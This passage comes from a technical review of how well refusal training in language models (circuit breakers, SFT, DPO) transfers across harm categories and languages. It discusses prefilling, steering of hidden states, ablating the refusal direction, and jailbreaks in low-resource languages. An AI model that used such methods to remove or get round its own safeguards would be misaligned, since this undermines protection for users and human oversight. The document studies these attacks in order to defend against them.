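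The Llama-3 figures also depend heavily on two attacks, prefilling and hidden-state steering, which account for 82 percent of the original model's total over the five settings because Llama-3 already resisted most of the rest. Its matrix therefore mainly shows whether the interruption works once an attacker has bypassed the refusal. The original Mistral was vulnerable in all five settings, so its matrix covers a wider range of failures.

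Mistral's good result is suspicious. With RR trained on all the data, Mistral had an average ASR of 7.0 percent over the same six settings, while the copies trained only on general harm or only on misinformation stayed below that in every category. It would be strange if removing most of the harmful examples made a model safer overall. One explanation is that training on a single category disrupted Mistral more broadly, so that it broke down on many inputs, harmful or not. Elsewhere in the paper, the RMU loss produced a similar trade-off. It brought Mistral's ASR down to 2.8 percent but also lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, from 7.5 to 7.1. Zou and colleagues give no benign refusal rates or ability scores for the single-category copies, so this explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out.

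### The missing comparison with text training

Zou and colleagues did not train any copies with SFT or DPO on the same six categories. Their experiment shows that RR can transfer between kinds of harm, but not that it transfers better than text training would. A matching experiment would use each method to train copies on one category at a time. It would also need separate matrices for plain requests and prefilling, the attack on which hidden-state methods most consistently beat NPO.

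Tests of refusal trained on text often hold out individual prompts but not whole harm categories. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, uses refusals of harmful requests from 11 categories and keeps those requests separate from its test set. This design can test whether a model refuses new requests about familiar kinds of harm, but not whether training it to refuse fraud requests also makes it refuse malware requests.

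### Harm directions for separate categories

Values within the rows of the Llama-3 matrix clearly vary more than they would if harm were a single feature that training always found. This could mean that the model represents different harms separately or that narrow training misses what they share. Measurements of hidden states help a little to distinguish these explanations.

In an exploratory report that has not been peer reviewed, Maruyama and Pace computed a separate direction for each of seven kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B. They repeated this on 39 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

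The seven directions were related but remained distinct at every stage. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons formed a fairly tight group. Privacy violations stayed furthest from that group, with hate speech and discrimination in between. Most of this arrangement was in place early in pretraining. SFT on text then moved the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to the general harm direction.

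A moderate cosine between two of these directions is weak evidence of a shared harm feature, because Maruyama and Pace subtracted the same harmless average from each harmful one. Suppose the average hidden states for fraud, violence and harmless requests are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The fraud direction is then (1, 0, −1) and the violence direction is (0, 1, −1). Their cosine is 0.5, even though the fraud and violence averages have a cosine of 0.

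Detection scores can overstate what a model knows about harm. In the same report, Maruyama and Pace measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their directions scored above 0.9 even at the start of training, when the model could not have had any concept of harm. These early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 after a language model reworded the test prompts, because most of the apparent knowledge had come from shared vocabulary.

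*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three models that fulfilled 97 to 98 percent of the harmful requests in a benchmark after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. Probes could still separate harmful from benign requests in the models' later layers, with an AUC above 0.97. The models apparently still represented the difference, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that training a model to comply barely changed its harm scores. This would support the claim for hidden-state training, but if the harmful and benign prompts differed in vocabulary, the probes could have scored well without any general representation of harm.

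### Many directions for refusal

Refusal may be more unified than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026) compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal and other non-compliance. Some concerned safety, such as help with crimes, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as human. Many of the directions, measured in the hidden state just before the answer begins, differed substantially. The direction for incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with a general safety direction.

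Within one dataset, however, the directions for different kinds of harm were much closer. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, and every pair among the dataset's four categories had a cosine of at least 0.73. Two general safety directions from different datasets had a cosine of only 0.66. Changing the dataset altered the direction more than changing the category did. This is a reason to be careful with claims about how many kinds of harm or refusal a model distinguishes.

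Hawasly and Boughorbel also added each direction to the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that all eleven acted as a single control for refusal and differed mainly in how the model phrased it. For example, adding a direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not a person. At the strength they report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 98 percent of harmful requests, but also 88 to 100 percent of benign ones. Directions will look alike when each is strong enough to make the model refuse nearly everything.

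Removing the directions revealed larger differences. Gemma refused none of the harmful test requests without the direction for help with crimes, but still refused 45 percent without the one for humanizing requests. Hawasly and Boughorbel examined the overlap more closely using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. Many kinds of refusal shared a small set of features, while a larger number were specific to particular topics or styles. Piras, Mura and colleagues likewise found in *SOM Directions Are Better than One* (2026) that several closely related directions describe refusal better than a single one.

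A shared core of refusal features would help text training as well as hidden-state training. If a model already uses the same features to refuse different kinds of harmful requests, SFT on fraud only needs to connect more inputs to those features. Transfer to other harm categories then depends on which inputs become connected, and the refusal directions don't show which ones do.

### Pruning one category and testing the others

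Better evidence for something shared comes from an experiment that removed weights instead of training refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave each weight W a score based on a harmful answer:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

L is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes L by roughly −I, so removing a weight whose score I is −0.02 raises L by about 0.02 and makes the answer less probable. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

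They then used one category of harm to choose which weights to remove, and tested the model on another. Removing weights that supported malware answers substantially reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content, and almost all other pairs of categories gave similar results. The tests combined prefilling with an attack that disables refusal, so the effect did not depend on the model refusing. The weights for malware and physical harm also overlapped considerably, but the weights for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

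Pruning based on malware carried over to many other harms, whereas RR trained on cybercrime left Llama-3 open to most other harms. This supports the view that different harms share some mechanisms and that narrow RR training did not affect them. The comparison is loose because Orgad and colleagues used the later Llama-3.1-8B and scored the usefulness of harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

The pruning results also help explain how harm categories can have separate directions but share a mechanism for producing harmful answers. After pruning, the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, so producing harmful content and recognizing it rely on largely different weights. Directions measured on a prompt may reflect recognition, which can differ by category even if the mechanism for producing harmful answers is shared. A loss applied to the answer's hidden states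 could, in principle, act on that shared mechanism.

Text training also seems to change the mechanism that produces harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues pruned versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of training. After SFT, pruning worked mainly through refusal, and its benefit disappeared when they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, pruning reduced harmful answers even without refusal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that token losses only add refusal to an otherwise unchanged model. However, they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of alignment training from that of more training in general.

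Mistral fits this account poorly. After disabling refusal in Mistral-7B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues found no separable set of harmful weights, yet RR transferred between categories better on Mistral than on Llama-3. Either RR can transfer without a compact shared mechanism, or the numbers in the Mistral matrix are low partly because the model breaks down too readily.

### When a held-out category is not really held out

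The categories overlap, so the lottery email could count as fraud, an illegal activity or cybercrime, and a catch-all label such as general harm can contain examples of nearly everything. The Llama-3 matrix shows signs of this. The copy trained on general harm fulfilled 2.3 percent of requests about illegal activities, while the copy trained on illegal activities fulfilled 8.2 percent. The second copy should have done better on its own category, unless the general harm data included many similar requests or was simply better. Broad categories may therefore have an advantage partly because they include examples of the test category under a different label.

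Orgad and colleagues removed training prompts that belonged to both categories in a pair. For example, when they chose weights using malware prompts and tested on privacy violations, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. Zou and colleagues describe no such step for their six categories.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The wording filter that Zou and colleagues used would catch a copied request but could miss a thorough paraphrase. For example, a request to tell a woman about her ten-million-dollar prize may share few words with a request to inform someone of an unexpected fortune. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes a more careful procedure that removes near-duplicates automatically, then checks manually for trivial paraphrases of the test prompts. That check protects a test on new prompts, but a test on new categories also needs a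 check for paraphrases between every pair of categories.

If the starting model already refuses a category of requests, transfer to that category can look complete even when the new training has done nothing. In the harassment column for Llama-3, four of the six copies fulfilled fewer than 2 percent of the requests. These low figures probably reflect real protection under these attacks, because the copy trained on cybercrime fulfilled 36 percent and the copy trained on chemical and biological harm fulfilled 53 percent. Plain requests alone would have been far less informative, since the original Llama-3 already refused most of them. A row for the original model in each matrix would have shown whether the new training caused the refusals.

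## Checking whether languages share a representation of harm

Suppose a model learns to refuse from English examples and then receives the lottery request in Zulu. A loss computed on English text changes the model's weights in response to English hidden states, so the learned refusal can carry over to Zulu only if harmful Zulu text produces similar states. It therefore makes sense to compare hidden states across languages before counting refusals.

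The arithmetic of a LoRA adapter shows how similar they have to be. The smallest possible adapter has one pair of vectors, a and b. For a hidden state h, it adds this to a layer's output:

$$\Delta = b\,(a \cdot h)$$

Suppose training on English has aligned the vector a with the harmfulness direction. If the English request has a component of 10 along that direction and the Zulu request has a component of 4, the adapter pushes the Zulu state only 40 percent as far. If the model represents harm in Zulu along a direction at right angles to a, the adapter does nothing. Real adapters have more pairs of vectors, but transfer still needs both a shared direction and a large enough component along it. The same requirements apply to SFT and DPO, which can train the same adapters.

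### Removing an English refusal direction in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated a set of harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages, including German, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They computed a refusal direction as a difference of means at the template tokens, choosing the layer and token position where removing it reduced refusal the most. To remove a direction r of length 1 from a hidden state h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along it, at every layer and every token:

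$$h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h)$$

Removing the English direction made every tested model answer many more harmful requests in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B also brought compliance close to or above 90 percent in all the languages that Wang and colleagues call safety-aligned, meaning those in which the models normally refuse. Adding the English direction made the models answer fewer harmful requests, and Gemma answered none in most languages.

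These experiments are interventions, so they are better evidence than a correlation between hidden states. They show that refusal in Thai depends on nearly the same direction as refusal in English. They are also some evidence against the claim that text training is superficial, because Llama-3.1 learned to refuse through SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which both act on output text.

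The experiments show less about harm, because Wang and colleagues discarded the harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer before they computed each direction. The remaining requests were both harmful and likely to be refused, so the direction mixes the two properties that Zhao and colleagues separated. Wang and colleagues accept that their analysis concerns a stage after the model has identified harm. Because of this selection, the directions also describe what happens when a request triggers refusal, not how often harmful requests in a given language trigger it. In Yoruba, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.9 percent of harmful requests before any intervention, so removing a direction could change its behaviour on only the remaining 17.1 percent.

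### Why jailbreaks in other languages still work

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. In their account, the refusal direction is the same across languages, but the two groups lie closer together outside English, so some harmful requests are not far enough along that direction to trigger refusal. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap.

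*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. These languages are low-resource, meaning little text and few language tools exist for them.

| Model | Language | Harmful requests answered (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | German | 3.5 | 0.22 |
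| Llama-3.1-8B | Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | English | 4.9 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tajik | 92.0 | 0.07 |

The Llama scores only weakly support the explanation. Yoruba has a higher score than German, although Llama answered more than twenty times as many harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's higher score to clusters that are compact but poorly separated, which makes the score a doubtful measure of what they wanted to show. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, separation and refusal decline together almost perfectly.

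Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the explanation more directly. They computed the average difference in hidden states between harmful requests that a model answered and those it refused in the same language. Subtracting this difference from the hidden states of answered requests made the models refuse at least 75 percent of them in each of six languages. Adding it to the hidden states of refused requests made the models answer between 20 and 100 percent of them. The hidden states of answered requests were therefore shifted in a consistent way that the researchers could reverse.

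Ivanova's replication also shows where the universality ends. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B answered after losing each language's direction.

| Direction removed | English (%) | Belarusian (%) | Bashkir (%) | Tajik (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
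| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Removing the English direction raised compliance in every language. The rise was only 7 points in Tajik, but the model already answered 92 percent of harmful requests in that language. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, and in Bashkir it raised the refusal rate from 12.1 to 27.8 percent when it should have lowered it. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusal don't reliably control refusal in any language. That is too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian. Noise may explain part of the pattern, because there are few Tajik refusals from which to estimate a direction.

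The first row of directions is the most relevant to training on English, and its results are encouraging. But adding the English direction lowered compliance only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik, compared with 1 percent in Belarusian. Although the model used the English direction in the few cases where it refused in Bashkir or Tajik, strengthening that direction did not make it refuse consistently.

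### Weak links to English in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more negative conclusion. The paper studies Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and then rewrote them to suit local usage and culture, producing pairs of literal and localized prompts with the same harmful intent.

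At layer 16, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of safe prompts from that of harmful ones, separately for English and for each other language. They then calculated how much of the English difference the other language retained:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{English} \cdot r_{other}}{r_{English} \cdot r_{English}} \times 100$$

A value of 100 percent means harmful prompts in the other language move as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. A negative value means they move the opposite way.

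| Retained component (%), literal / localized | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1 / 1.9 | −0.6 / −2.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 | 3.7 / 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | 5.8 / 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 / 0.5 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.1 / −2.3 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10 percent. Its cosine with the English direction was 0.46, while all the others were between −0.15 and 0.15. Within each language, the literal and localized directions had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 with each other. Oppong and colleagues infer that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to their safety mechanisms.

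The similarity between the directions for literal and localized prompts is weak support for that inference. Both directions are computed by subtracting the same safe average, which inflates their cosine similarity, as with Maruyama and Pace's harm directions. Some of the models also seem not to have understood the prompts. Qwen2.5 mistook a Twi request for Wolof and replied in French. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as a clear case of understanding without refusal, but their appendix notes on that example describe the model's understanding as limited.

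The low retained components may also come from differences between datasets. The safe English prompts came from a safety dataset, while the safe Twi prompts came from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the other languages used further sources. Each difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore includes a difference between datasets. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, the English direction is (4, 0), and the harmful Swahili prompts average (3, 5). If the safe Swahili prompts average (0, 5), subtracting that average gives a Swahili direction of (3, 0), and the retained component is 75 percent. If safe prompts from another source average (3, 1), the Swahili direction becomes (0, 4) and the retained component is zero, although the harmful prompts are the same.

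Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and recommend testing it by intervening on the hidden states. They also warn that the models break Amharic into many small tokens, which may distort its hidden states before the models process harm. To check behaviour, they calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with one of a set of standard refusals, which averaged about 1 percent for both kinds of prompt. The models therefore rarely refused in a standard way, but garbled answers and unexpected changes of language also lower the figure.

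### From registering harm to refusing in Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) examined Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They paired each of 100 harmful requests with a closely matched harmless one. They translated the same pairs into every language they tested (English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam), so a difference between datasets cannot explain their results.

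The language of a prompt was harder to identify from the hidden states in the middle of the model than at the start or end. A classifier identified it correctly 99.6 percent of the time at layer 1, 40 percent at layer 11 and 96 percent at layer 18, the last layer. Guessing would be correct 17 percent of the time. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions of the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction.

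The harm signal was nevertheless stronger in English. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, roughly 60 to 67 percent as long. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap between languages does not come from a failure to detect harm, but a weaker signal could still contribute to it.

Kompella and Mahajan locate the main problem later in the model. The change in hidden states that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and it was by far the largest near the output. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 6 of 128 small networks, called experts, at most layers. For each language, they listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly associated with harmful prompts. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its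 ten with each Indian language. At layer 18, it shared at most two, about what chance would produce.

So harmful requests in Hindi and English look alike in the middle of the model, but different experts process them just before the output. A fault in the Hindi experts could prevent refusal even if the model's middle layers had represented the harm. Kompella and Mahajan call this a candidate mechanism because they measured which experts were active but did not swap them between languages. Another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had the same pattern of shared experts in the middle and separate ones at the end. The finding may not extend to languages such as Twi, because Sarvam's developers built the model specifically for Indian languages.

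### Features whose meaning changes with language

The features that sparse autoencoders find in hidden states are less consistent across languages. In an informal analysis of the small Gemma-2-2B model, one feature predicted refusal in English but compliance in Japanese. Many other features associated with refusal in English lost that association in Japanese, Dutch or Spanish. If this is typical, a loss that acts on an English refusal feature could have no effect in another language, or even the wrong effect.

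The evidence is thin, however. The autoencoder had about 16,000 features, and testing that many at the usual 5 percent threshold could produce up to 800 apparent refusal features by chance. Such features would fail to predict refusal in another language. The analysis also judged refusal from only the first 30 tokens of each answer, which might miss a Japanese refusal that comes after a polite opening. Finally, *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent other languages weakly.

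Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) ran a larger study, *When Safety Speaks a Language*, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages. For every layer and language, they selected the five features that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best predicted safe ones. Languages shared these features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted safety best in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the late safety features had similar directions to features that identify the language, while in Gemma the two kinds were mostly separate.

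English was the most isolated of the eight languages, even though English refusal directions transferred well. These results are compatible because a direction sums the contributions of many features, so one feature can change sign without changing the total much. Two languages can also use the same features but rank them differently, in which case a comparison of the top five would find little overlap.

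### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish whether a harmfulness direction exists from how strongly a prompt activates it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured both in 23 languages. They averaged over harmful and harmless prompts from ten high-resource languages to get one harmfulness direction, then used it to score prompts in the other languages. In six low-resource languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases. But these harmful prompts scored lower than those in high-resource languages, and the models refused only half as many of them.

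Suppose a model starts to refuse when a prompt scores 5 along the direction. Harmful English prompts average 8 and harmless ones 2, while harmful Swahili prompts average 4 and harmless ones 0. The direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in both languages, but the average harmful Swahili prompt scores too low to trigger refusal. This fits both the shared direction that Wang and colleagues found and the weaker signal that Kompella and Mahajan measured.

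These results still partly conflict with those of Oppong and colleagues. For Swahili in Qwen2.5-7B and Amharic in Llama-3.1-8B, their retained components are negative, so harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on the English direction. Aziz and colleagues tested the same models and languages and found that harmful prompts scored higher. The two studies used different layers for Llama but almost the same layer for Qwen, so the choice of layer alone cannot explain the conflict. The choice of safe prompts is a more likely cause, because Aziz and colleagues translated one set of harmless prompts into every language. Their method may inflate the AUC, however, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different English datasets, and translation would carry any difference in style or subject into every language.

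A model can also fail to refuse a harmful prompt even when the harm is detectable in its hidden states. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states and added the harmfulness direction whenever it flagged a prompt. In Qwen, the classifier flagged 84 percent of harmful Amharic prompts, but the model refused only 38 percent of those, even with the direction added. In Gemma, by contrast, 94 percent of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed.

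If harmful Amharic text barely activates the English harmfulness direction, training on English will have little effect in Amharic, whichever loss the developer uses. If the harm signal is present but the later steps towards refusal fail, a loss on hidden states may have an advantage over a loss on text. RR changes the harmful state itself, so it doesn't need the model to complete a refusal in Amharic. It also acts at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3's 32, near the middle layers where languages share the most. RepBend applies its distance term from layer 20 to the end, where languages have more separate features, so by this reasoning it should transfer less well from English.

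## Testing refusal in languages absent from safety training

If harmful text in two languages produces similar hidden states in the middle of a model, RR trained on English should also stop harmful answers in the other language. Zou and colleagues tested this in 2024 with translated requests. Later papers report results for SFT, DPO and several methods that use the model's internals. Most of the later methods also train on text in the target languages, so their results mainly show how to add protection in a language, not whether English training already provides it.

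### How a translated test works

Zou and colleagues translated HarmBench requests with Google Translate, gave them to the model, translated its answers back into English and passed the results to the usual judge. For the lottery request in Zulu, an attack succeeds only if every step works. The translation must still ask for a fraudulent email, the model must understand it and write one, and the English back-translation must be recognizable as fraud. The measured rate is therefore roughly a product:

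$$\text{ASR} = q \cdot u \cdot h$$

In this section, q is the share of requests whose harmful meaning survives translation in both directions, u is the share of those that the model understands well enough to answer, and h is the share of understood requests that it fulfils. Suppose h is 25 percent in both Italian and Zulu, but q times u is 100 percent in Italian and 20 percent in Zulu. The ASR is then 25 percent in Italian and 5 percent in Zulu, although the model fulfils the requests it understands equally often in both languages.

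Translation errors are a known problem. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. One found that harms made up of several elements often change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them. Another developed a translation method to preserve toxicity. The back-translation step has more support, because a third study found that translating text into English before classifying it detected toxicity better than multilingual classifiers did for most low-resource languages.

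Even a perfectly translated test set covers only harms that someone first described in English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A translated list of English requests is unlikely to include such a case.

### The LSR benchmark for West African languages

One alternative is to write the requests in the target language. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, did this for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, with 14 harmful requests in each. They cover physical harm, poisons, targeted violence and historical or cultural pretexts. Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and compared its refusal rate in each language, R_L, with its rate on matched English requests, R_EN. The benchmark's summary measure is the share of English refusals that disappears:

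$$RCD = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{EN}}$$

| Language | Refusal rate (%) | Published RCD | RCD from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | about 55 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The published values are simple differences between the refusal rates, so they understate the loss as Faruna defines it. The ranking of the four languages is uncertain because each rate is based on only 14 requests, and a different response to one of them would change the rate by 7 percentage points. If Gemini refused 5 of 14 requests in Igala, the 95 percent confidence interval for its refusal rate there runs from about 16 to 61 percent. The gap between English and Igala is too large for sample size alone to explain.

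The difference in refusals may not be due to language, because the English requests were blunt while the others used culturally familiar framings such as royal authority, traditional medicine or folklore. Faruna reasonably argues that a safe model should refuse both because the intent is the same, but Karne's experiments showed that softer wording sharply reduces refusals even within English. A clean test would need to include the same framings in English and report their refusal rates separately.

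Another problem is that LSR detects refusals by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so a refusal written in Yoruba counts as compliance unless it is shorter than 20 words.

Incoherent answers make a model look safer when judged by its attack success rate and less safe when judged by its refusal rate. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in Igala, of which 30 are refusals, 30 are harmful and 40 are long but meaningless. Its attack success rate and refusal rate are both 30 percent. The meaningless answers would be wrongly included if the remaining 70 percent were read as safe handling in the first case or compliance in the second, so the three outcomes need to be counted separately.

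### Circuit breakers in six languages

Zou and colleagues tested refusal in two high-resource languages (Mandarin and Italian), two medium-resource ones (Ukrainian and Thai) and two low-resource ones (Zulu and Guarani). They don't mention any safety examples in these languages when describing RR's training data. The only defence in the comparison trained on output text is R2D2, an adversarially trained Mistral model.

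| ASR (%) | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Llama-3 relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 50.7 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 3.3 | 87 |
| Italian | 50.7 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 26.6 | 3.7 | 86 |
| Ukrainian | 50.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 3.3 | 84 |
| Thai | 31.2 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 2.9 | 87 |
| Zulu | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 37 |
| Guarani | 14.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 69 |
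| High-resource average | 50.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 25.7 | 3.5 | 86 |
| Medium-resource average | 40.9 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 21.7 | 3.1 | 86 |
| Low-resource average | 10.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 63 |
| Overall average | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 82 |

On Llama-3, RR's protection carried over almost fully to the first four languages. RR's relative reduction on plain English requests was 90 percent, so the transfer ratio is about 0.95 for both the high-resource and medium-resource groups. This fits the finding that languages share a harmfulness direction in the middle layers. On Mistral, the reduction varied more by language, at 87 percent in Italian but only 59 percent in Thai.

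The low-resource average is much harder to interpret, mainly because of Zulu. Before RR, Llama-3 fulfilled 4.6 percent of Zulu requests, a smaller share than in English. This is probably because it often failed to understand the request or write a usable answer, which makes u small in the formula above, rather than because it was more careful in Zulu. The percentages in the table rise in steps of about 0.4 points, which implies roughly 240 requests per language. If so, RR reduced the harmful answers in Zulu from about 11 to 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

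Guarani is more informative. Its starting ASR was lower than in the first four languages but higher than Llama-3's rate in English. The number of harmful answers fell from about 39 to 12. After RR, the ASR was between 2.9 and 5.0 percent in all six languages, so the smaller relative reductions in Zulu and Guarani come mostly from their lower starting rates.

A few judging errors would also distort the Zulu figure more than the others. Suppose 2 percentage points of every rate were judging errors that no training could remove. Without them, the reduction would be 65 percent instead of 37 in Zulu, and 93 percent instead of 86 in Italian. Zou and colleagues' manual checks probably kept the true error below 2 points, but a checker who sees only the English back-translation cannot correct a bad translation.

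Another possibility is that RR made the models break down on Guarani text in general, which would also lower the ASR. Testing benign requests in the same languages would show whether this happened, but Zou and colleagues measured refusals of benign requests only in English.

Earlier studies found low-resource languages more dangerous. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, a 2023 study bypassed GPT-4's refusals 79 percent of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15 percent in high-resource ones. Zou and colleagues note that their results don't show this trend and leave the question open. A likely explanation is that GPT-4 understood Zulu well enough to give harmful answers, while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often did not.

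R2D2 had a lower average ASR than Mistral with RR (4.7 against 7.3 percent), and its ASR was lower in four of the six languages. Thai accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in the average. The result counts against the idea that training on outputs cannot transfer across languages, but it is weak evidence that R2D2 refuses better. R2D2 fulfilled 16.5 percent of plain requests in English and only 5.8 percent in Mandarin. Ordinary Mistral fulfilled about half the requests in Mandarin, so Mandarin itself was not the obstacle. Either R2D2's refusals somehow worked better in translation than in English, or its training had damaged its ability to answer in other languages. The second explanation is plausible because R2D2 also scored much lower than ordinary Mistral on MT-Bench (6.0 against 7.6).

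### SFT, DPO and RLHF across languages

*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu et al., 2026) compares a wider range of text-based methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o as the judge. The tests use two multilingual sets of harmful requests, MultiJail and AdvBench-x. ORPO is a preference method like DPO but uses no reference copy of the model. MPO (multilingual reward gap optimization) trains a model to favour safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as in English.

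| ASR (%) | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | MultiJail average | AdvBench-x average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 34.9 | 24.4 |
| SFT | 12.7 | 9.8 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 39.4 | 25.0 | 10.6 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 17.1 | 6.9 |
| ORPO | 9.5 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

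The single-language columns are from MultiJail. DPO reduced the ASR by 84 percent in Chinese, 54 percent in Bengali and only 2 percent in Swahili, where SFT made no improvement. But DPO can reduce the ASR in Swahili, since on AdvBench-x it lowered the rate from 48.6 to 18.2 percent, a reduction of 62 percent. MPO did much better than DPO in every language, so the choice of output-based method matters a lot.

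These reductions are less certain than they look. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports identical DPO results for the four languages that both papers cover, but very different rates for the original model. For Bengali on AdvBench-x, Miao and colleagues give the original model's rate as 40 percent, while Zhang and colleagues give 66 percent in one table and 73 percent in another. At least one paper must have combined results from separate test runs. It is also unclear which languages the SFT and DPO data covered, so the table cannot show how far English training alone would transfer.

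Faruna cites a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues as finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduced harmful output by about 45 percent in high-resource languages and 20 percent in low-resource ones. These figures are consistent with the DPO results, but without the starting rates it's impossible to tell how much harmful output remained.

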